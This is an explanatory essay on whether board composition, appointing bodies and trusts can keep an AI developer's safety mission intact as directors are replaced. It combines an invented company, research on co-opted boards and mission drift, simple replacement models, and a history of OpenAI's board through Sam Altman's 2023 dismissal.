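# Can board composition preserve an AI developer's safety mission as directors are replaced?

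## What can a board do for a safety mission, and why does it matter who comes next?

A board of directors is the small group with final legal authority over a corporation. In most companies, the directors' job is to look after the owners' investment. A few developers of artificial intelligence (AI), including OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, also rely on their boards to put safety ahead of revenue when the two conflict.

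The founders of an AI developer with a safety mission can choose its first directors carefully, but as directors leave, other people will choose some of their replacements, who may weigh safety against revenue differently. A mission-aligned director is one who would put the stated mission first when safety and revenue conflict. It is an open question whether a company can keep a majority of mission-aligned directors once its founders have gone.

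Larkfield AI is an invented company whose charter, the founding document filed with the state, gives its purpose as developing AI safely for the benefit of humanity. The founders chose all five of its directors for their concern about dangerous AI. In Larkfield's third year a new model is ready for sale, and the sales staff expect $300 million from it in the first three months. But in the last round of testing, the model helped a tester break into a replica of a hospital's computer network. The safety staff want three months to find out how and block it. The chief executive would rather release the model now and patch it later. The directors hear both sides and vote four to one to wait.

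OpenAI held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra over security concerns, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026). Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee of OpenAI's nonprofit board, testified in court that the committee had formally requested a delay twice and had met no pushback. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group critical of OpenAI's restructuring, reported the testimony.

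### What directors do

Most large American companies incorporate in Delaware, so Delaware law usually determines what a board can do. The Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* subchapter puts every corporation's business under its board's direction, unless the charter provides otherwise. The State of Delaware's guide, *The Delaware Way*, lists the board's main decisions as setting long-term plans and strategy, and hiring and firing senior executives. Some major transactions also need the shareholders' consent. A board normally acts by majority vote, so three directors can decide any question at a full meeting of Larkfield's board.

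With those powers, Larkfield's directors can respond to the hospital finding by ordering the delay or by asking for more test data, which may hold up a release without a formal order. Kolter testified that this had happened "many other times" at OpenAI. The directors can also adopt a standing rule that no model goes on sale while such a finding is unresolved, and they can replace a chief executive who ignores the rule. Replacing the chief executive is probably their strongest power, because a board votes on a handful of matters a year while the chief executive decides hundreds.

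Directors are much weaker at finding things out, because they rely on managers for nearly everything they know about a model. Under the State of Delaware's guide, they should read what managers give them critically, but only the material relevant to the decision at hand. If nobody tells Larkfield's directors about the hospital test, the board won't hold a vote.

Directors also have a fiduciary duty, which is a legal duty to act loyally and carefully for the organisation. A Larkfield director who voted for early release because a family firm had a sales contract that depended on it would break that duty. But under the business judgment rule, Delaware courts will not second-guess a decision that unconflicted directors made carefully and in good faith, even if it turns out badly. Larkfield's board could probably have voted four to one the other way and been just as safe in court, so the outcome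 depends largely on what the five directors care about.

The type of company determines which interests directors may weigh. According to a Delaware court's account, summarised in Law360's *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties* (2026), directors of an ordinary corporation work for the stockholders, who own whatever remains after the company has paid everyone else. On this account, directors may consider other groups' interests only as a means of serving the stockholders. A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects, and a public benefit named in its charter. If Larkfield is a PBC, its directors can consider the interests of the hospital's patients for their own sake. OpenAI's operating company and Anthropic are both PBCs.

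A board that must balance several goals has a harder job than one that maximises a single goal. *The governance of social enterprises* (Ebrahim, Battilana and Mair, 2014) identifies two difficulties for boards of organisations that pursue a social mission by commercial means. They must answer for both social and commercial performance, and they must answer to several groups who want different things. Anthropic makes a related point about its own legal form, saying that public benefit corporation (PBC) status permits directors to weigh the public interest but does not make them answerable to the public, because stockholders hold the rights to elect, remove and sue directors.

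### Who chooses the directors

The appointing body is the person or group with the legal power to choose and remove directors. In an ordinary company, that is the shareholders, who elect the directors. Holders of a majority of the shares can generally remove a director with or without a reason. Many companies also pay directors partly in stock. Anthropic concludes that all the main forms of accountability in corporate law push directors towards the stockholders' financial interests.

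A charter can change this default, for example by setting qualifications for directors or by staggering their terms so that only some seats come up for election each year. If Larkfield split its five seats into groups of two, two and one, an investor who bought most of the shares would need two annual meetings to install a majority, because shareholders can normally remove a director of a staggered board early only for cause.

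A company can also issue several classes of shares with different rights, and the Delaware Code allows a charter to give one class the power to elect particular directors. Only that class can then remove those directors without cause. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that when Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026, it planned five classes of common stock and offered only one for sale. Another class, which has no claim on profits, elects a majority of the board, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the registration document for the sale. Buying every share on offer would therefore not let an investor elect most of the directors.

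The holder of that special class is a purpose trust. An ordinary trust holds property for named people, such as a grandchild, but the trustees of a purpose trust manage property to achieve an aim. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who helped design the arrangement as outside counsel to Anthropic, explain this in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. A parent nonprofit can play a similar role. The OpenAI Foundation appoints every director of the company OpenAI Group PBC and can replace any of them at any time, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*.

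The members of a self-perpetuating board choose their own successors, as when a hospital's trustees vote to fill a vacancy. Law professor George Dent reports in *Corporate Governance Without Shareholders* that most American nonprofits work this way. Formally, such a board is accountable only to the law.

Put together, these powers form a chain:

appointing body → directors → chief executive → staff → decisions about models

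Anyone who wants a model handled cautiously ten years from now has to hope that caution passes through every link in the chain. But the chief executive can also shape the board. Dent writes that in practice a nonprofit's chief executive picks the board as much as the board picks the chief executive. Dent is arguing for stronger shareholders and draws on other people's studies of charities, few of which resemble an AI company, so the claim may not fully apply. Still, Larkfield's nominating committee, the directors who find and propose candidates, could ask the chief executive for names, since the chief executive knows people across the industry. After a few rounds, most directors would owe their seats to the person they oversee.

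### The succession problem

Founders who foresee this often use a mission lock, a legal or structural arrangement meant to stop later owners, directors or managers from abandoning a stated purpose. For example, a clause could forbid any change to Larkfield's purpose without the consent of an outside trust. Such a clause can preserve the wording for a very long time, but whoever is on the board at the time still has to decide whether "safely" requires waiting three months over a hospital test.

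Nine years later, all five of Larkfield's founding directors have left, but its charter is unchanged. A new model is ready, testers find a similar weakness, and the safety staff again ask for a three-month delay. The expected revenue is now $3 billion. The new directors are honest and well informed, and they vote four to one to release. They reason that a competitor will release a less careful model within weeks, and that Larkfield's income pays for its safety research. Anthropic itself writes that its ability to do effective safety research depends on building leading models, and that commercial success greatly helps to pay for them. Directors can sincerely accept each step of this reasoning and still make a decision the founders would not have made.

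A company can let a body that cares about the mission, rather than shareholders, appoint its directors. That body then has the same problem, because its members also leave.

| Who appoints the directors | How they do it | Who picks the appointers later |
|---|---|---|
| Shareholders | Vote at a meeting | Whoever buys the shares |
| Parent nonprofit | Its board appoints and removes | Usually the nonprofit's own sitting directors |
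| Purpose trust | Trustees vote a special class of share | At Anthropic, the sitting trustees |
| The board itself | Sitting directors fill vacancies | The same directors |

Turnover can be quick. Only Adam D'Angelo remains from the OpenAI board that briefly dismissed chief executive Sam Altman in November 2023, according to Inside Philanthropy. Anthropic chose the first members of its trust, who serve one-year terms, and trustees elect their successors. Power can also pass from one body to another. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the filing as leaving the founders largely in charge for now, with the trust taking over once enough of them have left.

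Small lapses in choosing successors add up. Suppose a departing Larkfield director has a 90% chance of being replaced by someone who shares the founders' priorities, and a lost seat is never regained. After one complete turnover of the board, 4.5 of the five seats are still mission-aligned on average. After three turnovers the average is about 3.6, and after seven it is 2.4, short of a majority. The numbers are invented and the model is crude. A watchful majority could win back a lost seat, which would slow the decline. But directors choose successors as a group, so once three of the five no longer share the founders' priorities, they can fill the remaining seats with people like themselves.

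An extra level of trustees still gives the mission some protection. Trustees with no shares in Larkfield gain nothing from an early release, and anyone hoping to change the company's course has to win them over first and then wait for board seats to open. It is hard to say how much this helps in practice. In *Understanding and combating mission drift in social enterprises*, Cornforth (2014) includes careful selection and socialisation among the strategies for keeping commercial and social aims together. But Wolf and Mair (2019) observed that researchers still knew little about which features of governance keep such organisations true to their missions.

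### How to recognise drift

Mission drift is a lasting shift in an organisation's conduct away from its stated purpose, whether or not the wording of that purpose changes. Detecting it requires distinguishing between the stated purpose, the directors' priorities and the organisation's conduct, because any of them can change without the others.

A mission's stated purpose is the easiest part to track, because anyone can compare old and new documents. The software developer Simon Willison compared the mission statements in OpenAI's tax filings. The 2022 version added "safely" to the phrase about benefiting humanity, and the 2024 version cut nearly all the text, including that word. Fortune (2026) reported that every previous filing had contained the word, which Willison's comparison contradicts. The management scholar Alnoor Ebrahim drew attention to the deletion in *Does AI Serve Society or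 Shareholders*. The deletion is good evidence of a change in wording but weak evidence of anything else. Grimes (2019) points out that big banks published mission statements about integrity and trust before the financial crisis and took enormous risks anyway.

Directors' priorities are harder to see, because they may not show until safety and revenue conflict. Public statements help a little. When the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano joined OpenAI's nonprofit board in September 2026, he warned in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026) of a meaningful risk of catastrophic loss of control over AI, and advised the world to judge developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". The same advice applies to directors, since a statement on arrival is easy to make. Their votes, dissents, financial ties and choice of chief executive reveal more, as would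 minutes if outsiders could read them. At Larkfield, a drift in priorities might show in how directors use a meeting, if the founders spent most of it on the harm the model could do to a hospital and their successors on the cost of delay.

Conduct is what the company does, such as how long it tests, what it releases with problems unresolved, and how often it makes exceptions to its own rules. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter requires a PBC to give its stockholders a statement at least every two years with its objectives, its standards for measuring progress, and facts about the results. But the board picks the standards, and the company need not publish the statement unless its charter or bylaws require it. A single figure can also mislead. Two formal requests for delay at OpenAI could be many or few, depending on how many models the committee reviewed and how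 risky they were. It is more useful to compare similar decisions made at different dates, such as Larkfield's two votes.

A company's conduct can change without a board vote. *From mission drift to practice drift* describes a process that the people in an organisation do not intend, notice or want. For example, Larkfield's safety review might shrink from twelve weeks to three through small exceptions that were each reasonable, without any director deciding that three weeks was enough.

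A board can depart from past practice without betraying its mission. Grimes, Williams and Zhao (2019), in *Anchors Aweigh*, note that studies of drift tend to treat it as undesirable, while other management research holds that organisations must sometimes act inconsistently to adapt and survive. They use "drift" more broadly than the definition above, which excludes new policies that still serve the purpose. In a reply, Varendh-Mansson, Wry and Szafarz (2020), in *Anchors Aweigh?*, argued that researchers need a theory of "mission" before they can have one of "drift". Whether Larkfield's second board drifted, for example, depends on what "safely" means. It did if the word means that no known route to serious harm stays open, but perhaps not if it means doing less harm than the competitor would.

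Suppose instead that the second board released the model at once because engineers had built a new safeguard, and the hospital attack failed every time testers repeated it. This board acted differently from the first but had the same priority. This case is distinct from drift because the new fact bears on safety, outsiders could check it, and the directors gave it as their reason before the release. They would also presumably go back to waiting if the safeguard broke.

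The argument from competition is harder to judge, because a rival's plans do affect how much harm a delay would prevent, and directors who ignored them would be careless. But a company in a race can nearly always cite a rival as a reason to release. If the competitor's launch slips by six months, one test of the second board's sincerity is whether it reconsiders the safety staff's request or finds another reason to release.

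## Why would a board's priorities change as its members are replaced?

Larkfield's founders were replaced one vacancy at a time over nine years, and each successor was appointed for a sensible reason. Together, these appointments gave control of the company to people who would release a model with a known weakness, though the founders never agreed to that.

Large companies replace their directors slowly. Spencer Stuart (2026), an executive search firm, counted 364 new independent directors, who have no job at the company and no close business tie to it, at S&P 500 companies in 2026. They made up 7% of the total, and at that rate a board would take about 14 years to replace all its members.

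Researchers have mostly studied director selection at ordinary companies, where the worry is that directors will be too lenient with a chief executive who wastes shareholders' money. The findings apply to a safety mission only by analogy.

### The chief executive's influence

A chief executive who helps choose directors can favour people who won't cause trouble. *CEO Involvement in the Selection of New Board Members* (Shivdasani and Yermack, 1999) compared companies where the chief executive sat on the nominating committee, or where no such committee existed, with companies that had a nominating committee without the chief executive on it. When the chief executive was involved, companies appointed fewer independent directors and more "gray" outsiders, who have a conflict of interest, such as a lawyer whose firm works for the company. Share prices also responded less well when these companies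 appointed independent directors, perhaps because investors doubted their independence.

Shivdasani and Yermack studied American appointments from 1994 to 1996. After the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, the New York Stock Exchange and NASDAQ adopted rules that greatly reduced chief executives' direct role in nominations, but chief executives still had informal influence. Since 2003, American regulators have required companies to disclose who recommended each new independent director. In *Searching for Directors*, Ferri, Ou and Wang (2025) checked these disclosures for 20,746 appointments between 2010 and 2019 and found that companies had named the source for only 5,590, or 27%. Of those, search firms had recommended 42%, sitting independent directors 29%, and the chief executive or other executives about 20%.

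Ferri and colleagues found little support for the innocent explanation of executives' recommendations, that executives know strong candidates whom nobody else on the board could reach. The chief executive's candidates had no better executive experience than the independent directors' candidates, and they had less board experience and smaller networks. Among candidates who already had a direct tie to someone on the board, 84% of the chief executive's picks had a tie to the chief executive, compared with 49% of the independent directors' picks. Shareholders also cast more votes against the chief executive's picks once they were on the board.

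Using a search firm doesn't fully solve the problem. About a quarter of the candidates recommended by search firms had a direct tie to the board, and in 70% of those cases the tie was to the chief executive. Ferri and colleagues think the true share of candidates recommended by executives is higher than 20%, because companies have a reason not to disclose those recommendations. They could see only the successful candidates, and they do not claim that who recommends a director affects how the director later behaves.

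*Co-opted Boards* (Coles, Daniel and Naveen, 2014) examined whether such directors behave differently in office. It defined a director as co-opted if they joined the board after the current chief executive took office, regardless of who recommended them. The data covered S&P 1500 companies from 1996 to 2010, about 18,000 company-years. On average, 69% of directors counted as independent, but 47% were co-opted.

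Their main test was whether a chief executive was likely to lose the job after poor stock returns. They had to guess which departures were forced, so they counted every departure before age 60. At companies with an average share of co-opted directors, their measure of the link between returns and dismissal was 1.33. When the co-opted share was one standard deviation higher, at about 79% of the board, it was 0.48. On a fully co-opted board it was 0.09, so poor returns had almost no bearing on whether the chief executive stayed.

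The same one-standard-deviation rise was associated with about 7% more pay for the chief executive, or roughly $345,000 a year. The share of independent directors who were already on the board when the chief executive arrived predicted stricter oversight, while the overall share of independent directors explained little.

A successful chief executive might both stay long enough to see many new directors join and be hard to dismiss, without one causing the other. Coles and colleagues tried to account for this by comparing each company with itself over time and by using the 2002 exchange rules, which required a majority of independent directors. Companies that fell short had to add some, which raised the co-opted share for reasons unrelated to the chief executive's record. Most of the results held up, so the link between co-option and weak oversight is fairly convincing, at least for large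 listed companies in that period.

If the same chief executive has run Larkfield throughout, all five of its new directors are co-opted, and the board's strongest power, replacing the chief executive, is probably weaker in practice than on paper. Whether that hurts the mission depends on what the chief executive wants, because a friendly board could protect one who delays a launch for safety just as well as one who rushes it. *Not clawing the hand that feeds you* reports that co-opted boards are less likely to adopt rules for reclaiming executives' pay. *The bright side of co‐opted boards* reports that they encourage innovation, apparently because managers have less to fear if a risky project fails.

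Independent directors have the votes to turn down a chief executive's candidate, so it is not obvious why they would give way. The economists Benjamin Hermalin and Michael Weisbach offered an explanation in *Endogenously Chosen Boards of Directors and Their Monitoring of the CEO* (1998). Their model runs in four steps:

1. The directors see the company's results and revise their estimate of the chief executive's ability.
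2. If a replacement would probably do better, they dismiss the chief executive.
3. Otherwise, the two sides bargain over pay and over who will fill the empty seats.
4. The new board decides how closely to monitor the chief executive, and may still dismiss them if it learns something bad.

Monitoring takes effort, and some directors dislike it more than others. The chief executive would like a board of people who dislike it a lot, and can push for that in the third step if the directors think a good replacement chief executive would be hard to find. Suppose Larkfield's chief executive has just tripled revenue. The directors may accept a friendly candidate rather than risk the chief executive resigning. If revenue has halved instead, they can ignore the chief executive's wishes and appoint a sceptic.

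The model therefore predicts that boards grow less independent during a successful chief executive's tenure. This timing is bad for a safety mission because the chief executive gains influence over the board as revenue grows, which is also when a three-month delay costs the most.

### Money, contacts and famous names

Boards also choose people for their experience, wealth or fame. Spencer Stuart found that 64% of new S&P 500 directors in 2026 had experience as a chief executive or in finance, up from 59% a year earlier. Nonprofits often recruit directors for their money. Dent cites complaints that charities invite people for their wealth or famous name without asking whether they can do the job, sometimes on the understanding that they need not attend meetings.

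Wang and Elfenbein (2026), in *Business Executives on Nonprofit Boards*, used American tax filings for 2010 to 2021 to identify 5,442 nonprofits that appointed a business executive to their board after at least two years without one. They matched each to a similar nonprofit that, in the same year, added a director who was not a business executive. To make the comparison fairer, they included only organisations that had not changed their missions in the years just before. They then tracked both groups through the year of the appointment and the following two years.

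| Outcome | Change relative to matched nonprofits |
|---|---|
| Contributions | About 12% higher |
| Total revenue | About 10% higher |
| Average pay of the top five employees | About 4.5% higher |
| Chance of having changed the mission statement | 16.5 percentage points higher |
| Chance of having started a new programme | 1.4 percentage points higher |

Most of the edits to the mission statements were small. By a computer measure of meaning, the later statements were about 96–97% similar to the earlier ones. Donors did not seem to mind the changes, since contributions grew no more slowly at nonprofits that had made them.

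This is weak evidence of drift. A new mission statement may simply be clearer, and tax filings don't show whether the people a charity serves were better or worse off. A charity might also recruit an executive and rewrite its mission as parts of the same plan to expand, and matching can't rule that out. On the other hand, two years is a short time to look for gradual change, and the study covers only the first executive to join. Each additional executive on the board was associated with a further increase of 2.4 percentage points in the chance of a revised statement.

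The study's interviews are more informative about how drift could begin. Interviewees told Wang and Elfenbein that nominating committees often meet with fundraising staff to list board candidates from among existing donors, members and volunteers. One founder of two educational nonprofits called fundraising the "main concern" in finding board members, but also wanted a board that reflected the community's experience.

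An AI developer's needs are different, but it can make the same kind of choice. Say Larkfield is about to negotiate a huge contract for computing power, and its nominating committee wants someone who has run a cloud business. It finds several excellent candidates and picks the one with the best contacts, without asking what that person would have done about the hospital test. If three in ten qualified candidates are mission-aligned, a committee that never asks will appoint one about 30% of the time, even if none of its members is hostile to the mission.

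### Who leaves and what newcomers learn

A director who loses a serious argument may resign, or colleagues may want that director gone. If the same side keeps winning, the board gradually loses the people most willing to object. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a *Harvard Law Review* article, recounts the best-known example in AI, at OpenAI, where most of the directors who dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 had left by the time the crisis settled.

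One dramatic case is little evidence of how often this happens. Such departures also may not always hurt a mission. In Larkfield's first vote, only one director wanted to release the model, and that director's resignation would have made the board more cautious. Departures after conflict seem to strengthen whichever side is already ahead, so they endanger the mission once its supporters start losing votes.

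Newcomers may also adjust to the people around them. Even a director with strong views has to learn what is normal at the company, mostly from managers and longer-serving colleagues. A new Larkfield director who has seen only three-week safety reviews has no particular reason to think three weeks is short. According to Dent, nonprofit boards tend to deal with the problems that managers put in front of them, and chief executives often talk to a few key directors and leave the rest uninformed.

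There is less evidence that socialisation changes directors' priorities than that executives influence who is selected. Coles and colleagues tested a version of their measure that gave more weight to co-opted directors who had served longer, because such directors might grow closer to the chief executive and more influential with time. By this measure, poor returns did not make the chief executive's dismissal more likely on boards made up entirely of co-opted directors. But the weighted and unweighted measures have a correlation of 0.93, so the result can't show that directors' attitudes changed after they joined. Socialisation can also support the mission if newcomers learn from colleagues who still hold the founders' priorities.

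### When control passes to people who care less

Founders eventually sell shares, retire or die, and the people who take over may care less about harm to outsiders. Hart and Zingales (2017), in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*, built a small model of a founder in this position. The company can act in a "clean" way or a "dirty" way. The dirty way earns more profit but does damage to other people. Each person gives that damage some weight between 0, which means ignoring it, and 1, which means counting it as fully as profit. Whoever makes the decision will choose the clean way if:

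weight on damage > extra profit from the dirty way ÷ damage

This formula can be applied to Larkfield's first vote with invented numbers. Suppose the three-month delay would cost $300 million in profit, and immediate release would do $500 million of expected damage. The threshold is 300 ÷ 500, or 0.6. A founder who gives the damage a weight of 0.8 votes to wait, and a successor who gives it a weight of 0.4 votes to release.

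Nine years later the delay would cost $3 billion. If the expected damage has grown only to $3.5 billion, the threshold is about 0.86, and even the founder would now release. So a company's conduct can change a lot even when nobody's priorities have. An outsider who sees only the two decisions could easily blame the new directors for a choice the old ones would also have made.

Hart and Zingales also assume that people give weight to damage only when they feel responsible for the decision that causes it. In their model, someone who would vote against a dirty policy will still pay full price for shares in a dirty company if someone else chose the policy.

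This leads to what they call amoral drift, in which the market gradually pushes a public company away from its social commitments. In their argument, a bidder offers shareholders a high price and plans to make the company dirty. Each small shareholder knows that their own sale will hardly affect the outcome, so they feel little responsibility and sell. The bidder can win even if most shareholders would have preferred a clean company. Directors who see this coming may adopt the dirty policy themselves to keep control. Many directors also believe they have a legal duty to maximise the value of the shares, which can have the same effect even without a bidder.

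The takeover part of this theory doesn't fit OpenAI or Anthropic very well, since outside investors can't elect a majority of either board. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues that the pressure comes instead from "superstakeholders", the employees and suppliers who own a share of the company's future profits and whom the company cannot do without. A young AI company can seldom pay top researchers or cloud providers enough in cash, so it pays them partly in equity. An employee share sale in February 2024 valued OpenAI at $80 billion, up from $29 billion a year earlier. Superstakeholders have more leverage than ordinary shareholders, who can only complain or sell, because a research team can walk out and a cloud provider can turn off the servers. The article concludes that both companies will probably drift towards profit, because their safeguards protect mainly against pressure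 from shareholders.

This is a useful correction to the older theory, though the article describes its account of OpenAI as partly speculation. Employees threatened to quit after Altman's dismissal, perhaps for money, but perhaps also because they trusted Altman or thought the board had acted badly. The theory also deals more with what directors can do than with what they want. Directors who care about the mission as much as before may give in because the alternative is a company with no staff. The board's priorities change later, when a vacancy opens and it looks for someone employees and suppliers will accept.

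### A simple model of replacement

Some of these mechanisms could also bring mission-aligned people back onto a board, for example if a committee that wants a famous name happens to choose a famous safety researcher. The probabilities below, which are all invented, illustrate how losses and gains combine.

Suppose again that an aligned director's successor is also aligned with probability 0.9. This time a lost seat can come back: when a non-aligned director leaves, the successor is aligned with probability 0.3, which is the figure for the committee that never asked. If s is the average share of aligned seats, then after each complete turnover of the board the new share is:

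s′ = 0.9s + 0.3(1 − s)

| Complete turnovers | Aligned share, if seats can return | Aligned share, if lost seats never return |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 90% | 90% |
| 2 | 84% | 81% |
| 3 | 80% | 73% |
| 5 | 77% | 59% |
| 7 | 76% | 48% |

If seats can return to aligned directors, the aligned share of the board settles at 75%. At that level, each turnover loses a tenth of the aligned seats and regains three-tenths of the others, and both changes equal 7.5 percentage points. Without such returns, the aligned share keeps falling toward zero.

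The founders' choice of directors has little effect in the long run. After seven turnovers, 73% of directors would be aligned if none were at the start, and 76% if all were. The long-run share depends much more on how later vacancies are filled. If the chance that an aligned director is succeeded by another rose from 0.9 to 0.95, the share would settle at about 86%, and if it fell to 0.8, at 60%.

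The model can also include departures after conflict. Suppose aligned directors lose patience and serve three years on average, while the others serve six. Successors follow the same probabilities as before, so aligned directors still receive three-quarters of the appointments, but they now hold only 60% of the seats on average because they leave sooner.

The average share of aligned directors doesn't show how often they hold a majority. If the choice for each of five seats depends only on the director leaving it, with the original probabilities and equal terms, at least three directors will be aligned about 90% of the time. In reality, the majority has a say in filling every vacancy. Suppose instead that all five directors leave at once and the majority picks all five successors. An aligned majority picks an aligned director for each seat with probability 0.9, compared with 0.3 for a non-aligned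 majority.

If the five choices are independent of one another, an aligned majority almost always produces another one. It would need to make at least three bad choices out of five, so it survives a turnover with probability 0.991. A non-aligned majority gives way to an aligned one with probability 0.163. Over a long period, the chance of having an aligned majority is:

0.163 ÷ (0.163 + 0.009) ≈ 95%

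Once aligned directors lose their majority, regaining it takes about six complete board turnovers on average, or more than 80 years at the S&P 500's pace.

The 95% figure also depends on mistakes being independent. If the board instead trusts one person, perhaps the chief executive, to suggest all five names, then all five successors are aligned when that person judges well, and none are otherwise. An aligned majority then survives each turnover with probability 0.9 and, once lost, returns with probability 0.3, so it holds only 75% of the time. If one person suggests all the names in half of the turnovers and the choices are independent in the other half, it holds about 81% of the time.

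Real boards are probably somewhere in between. Ferri and colleagues found that most new directors came from search firms or other directors, which suggests some independence, but people who share a network can make the same mistake. Boards also rarely replace everyone at once, so the majority usually has time to notice a bad appointment before making the next one. This evidence doesn't establish the probabilities at any AI developer, but it does suggest that taking five names from one trusted adviser is riskier than taking one each from five people whose judgement is about as good.

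### When members think about the next vote

Each majority in this model picks directors without considering whom those directors will pick later. Economists have also studied groups whose members do consider this. Kevin Roberts's *Dynamic Voting in Clubs* (1999) examines groups whose members vote on whom to admit, knowing that anyone they admit will vote next time. *Dynamics and Stability of Constitutions, Coalitions, and Clubs* (2012), by Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin, develops a more general theory. It shows that a group may refuse a change that would make its members better off, because of the further changes that would follow.

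For example, suppose an outside trust chooses Larkfield's directors, and its trustees, from most to least cautious, are Ana, Ben and Cat. They are considering adding two security engineers, who are slightly less cautious than Cat but would help the trust understand reports like the one about the hospital. If the engineers join, they and Cat will have three of the trust's five votes, and the three of them would like to add two sales executives, who are even less cautious.

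Each trustee scores the possible trusts by how good a year under each would be:

| Trustee | Three members | Five, with the engineers | Seven, with the sales executives too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 6 | 7 | 2 |
| Ben | 5 | 7 | 3 |
| Cat | 4 | 6 | 8 |

All three would rather have five members than three. But Ana and Ben know that five members would become seven a year later. Over five years, Ben gets 25 points if the trust stays as it is. If the two engineers join, he gets 7 points in the first year and 3 in each of the next four, for a total of 19. Ana's total would fall from 30 to 15. Ana and Ben therefore vote no, and the trust turns the engineers away.

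The replacement model doesn't account for foresight. If trustees choose people partly for how those people will choose, an aligned majority could do better than 0.9 at keeping its seats. Ana and Ben have protected their priorities, but they understand the hospital report less well than they could have. Over many years, a group that keeps choosing this way might stay loyal to its mission but become steadily worse at pursuing it.

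The theory requires Ben to know what the engineers believe, predict correctly how they will vote next year, and care about years that are still far off. A trustee who looked only one year ahead would let the engineers in. A real trustee who liked them and never thought to ask about the sales executives might do the same.

Ben would also vote yes if the founding document limited the trust to five members and Cat and the engineers could not use their three votes to remove the limit.

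## What happened to OpenAI's mission as its board changed?

OpenAI's board has changed almost completely since the start of 2023, with most of the change coming in a single week. Of the nine directors at the start of that year, only Adam D'Angelo has served without a break. Over the same period, OpenAI grew from a research lab with one popular product into a company preparing to sell shares to the public, so the need for money may explain some changes that seem to be due to new directors.

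### Who has sat on the board

Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in December 2015.

| Period | Main directors who joined | Their backgrounds | Directors who left | Size at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015–2022 | Altman, Musk, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever, Holden Karnofsky, D'Angelo, Reid Hoffman, Tasha McCauley, Shivon Zilis, Will Hurd, Helen Toner | Technology founders and investors, AI research and policy, grantmaking, Congress | Musk, Karnofsky | 9 |
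| January–October 2023 | None | – | Hoffman, Zilis, Hurd | 6 |
| November 2023 | Bret Taylor, Lawrence Summers | Software business, US Treasury | Altman, Brockman, Sutskever, Toner, McCauley | 3 |
| 2024–January 2025 | Altman (again), Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Nicole Seligman, Fidji Simo, Paul Nakasone, Zico Kolter, Adebayo Ogunlesi | Medicine, law, consumer technology, the military, machine learning, finance | None | 10 |
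| Rest of 2025 | None | – | Simo, Summers | 8 |
| July–September 2026 | David Vélez, Robin Vince, Paul Christiano | Banking, AI safety research | None | 11 |

The nonprofit's directors chose their own successors, though a board seat sometimes came with a grant. Karnofsky, who then ran the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, joined in 2017 when it gave OpenAI $30 million, partly to gain a say in how OpenAI handled the risks of AI. Karnofsky left in 2021. Toner, an AI policy researcher who had once worked for Open Philanthropy, joined the same year, so in that case one director concerned with AI risk followed another.

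The directors who arrived after 2023 had mostly run or advised large institutions. According to Inside Philanthropy's *12 People to Know at the OpenAI Foundation* (2026), Desmond-Hellmann had led the Gates Foundation, Seligman had been Sony's general counsel, and Nakasone had headed the National Security Agency. OpenAI said it chose Desmond-Hellmann and Seligman for their experience of "navigating complex regulatory environments". The board had no specialist in AI safety from November 2023 until August 2024, when it added Kolter, who runs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University.

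The board has also become heavily co-opted by Coles and colleagues' definition, which counts directors who joined after the chief executive took office. Altman became chief executive in 2019. Of the five other directors in November 2023, all but Toner had joined before he did so. Of the ten other directors in late 2026, only D'Angelo had joined before then. Coles and colleagues associated boards with few co-opted directors with a readiness to dismiss a chief executive, and the 2023 board dismissed Altman.

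### The dismissal of Sam Altman

Three directors left OpenAI's board within a few months in 2023. Hoffman had investments in other AI companies, Zilis worked for Musk's company Neuralink, and Hurd was running for president. That left three employees (Altman, Brockman and Sutskever) and three outsiders (D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner), so a single new director could have given either group a majority. In November, The New York Times reported that the six had vetted four candidates for one vacancy and failed to agree on any.

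The departures also made it possible to dismiss Altman. Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, later testified in Musk's lawsuit against the company that he had considered removing Altman for at least a year. He had waited until most of the board was not obviously friendly to Altman. In the autumn he sent the three outside directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a pattern of lying and of setting executives against each other. Together, the four had enough votes on the six-member board to remove him. If Hoffman, Zilis and Hurd had stayed and supported Altman, the same four would have lost five to four.

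On Friday 17 November the other four directors dismissed Altman and removed Brockman as chair. They publicly gave one reason, that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with the board, and no examples. Brockman resigned that day. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive.

The directors had warned almost nobody. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, found out minutes before the announcement. Investors pressed for Altman's return, and employees were about to sell some of their shares at a price that valued the company at roughly $86 billion. On Sunday night the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch. Within hours Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and Brockman, and soon to anyone who wanted to follow them. More than 700 of about 770 employees, including Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to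 leave unless the directors resigned.

According to The New York Times, when executives told the directors that OpenAI could collapse, Toner replied that this could be consistent with its mission. A mission-aligned director might have to take that position, and few ordinary directors would. But Microsoft's offer to hire OpenAI's staff weakened her argument. If the staff moved together, they could continue the same work at a company whose directors had no duty to the mission, and the board would have closed OpenAI without slowing that work.

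Late on 21 November the two sides agreed that Altman would return as chief executive. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever gave up their board seats, D'Angelo kept his, and Taylor and Summers joined as directors acceptable to both sides. The departing directors kept Altman and Brockman off this initial board and got Altman to agree to an independent investigation. Microsoft gained a non-voting observer seat, which it gave up in July 2024. Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo chose the next group of directors, who joined in March 2024 along with Altman.

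The settlement interrupted the normal process in which directors choose their successors, because the old directors were negotiating their own removal with people who could cause the company's staff to leave.

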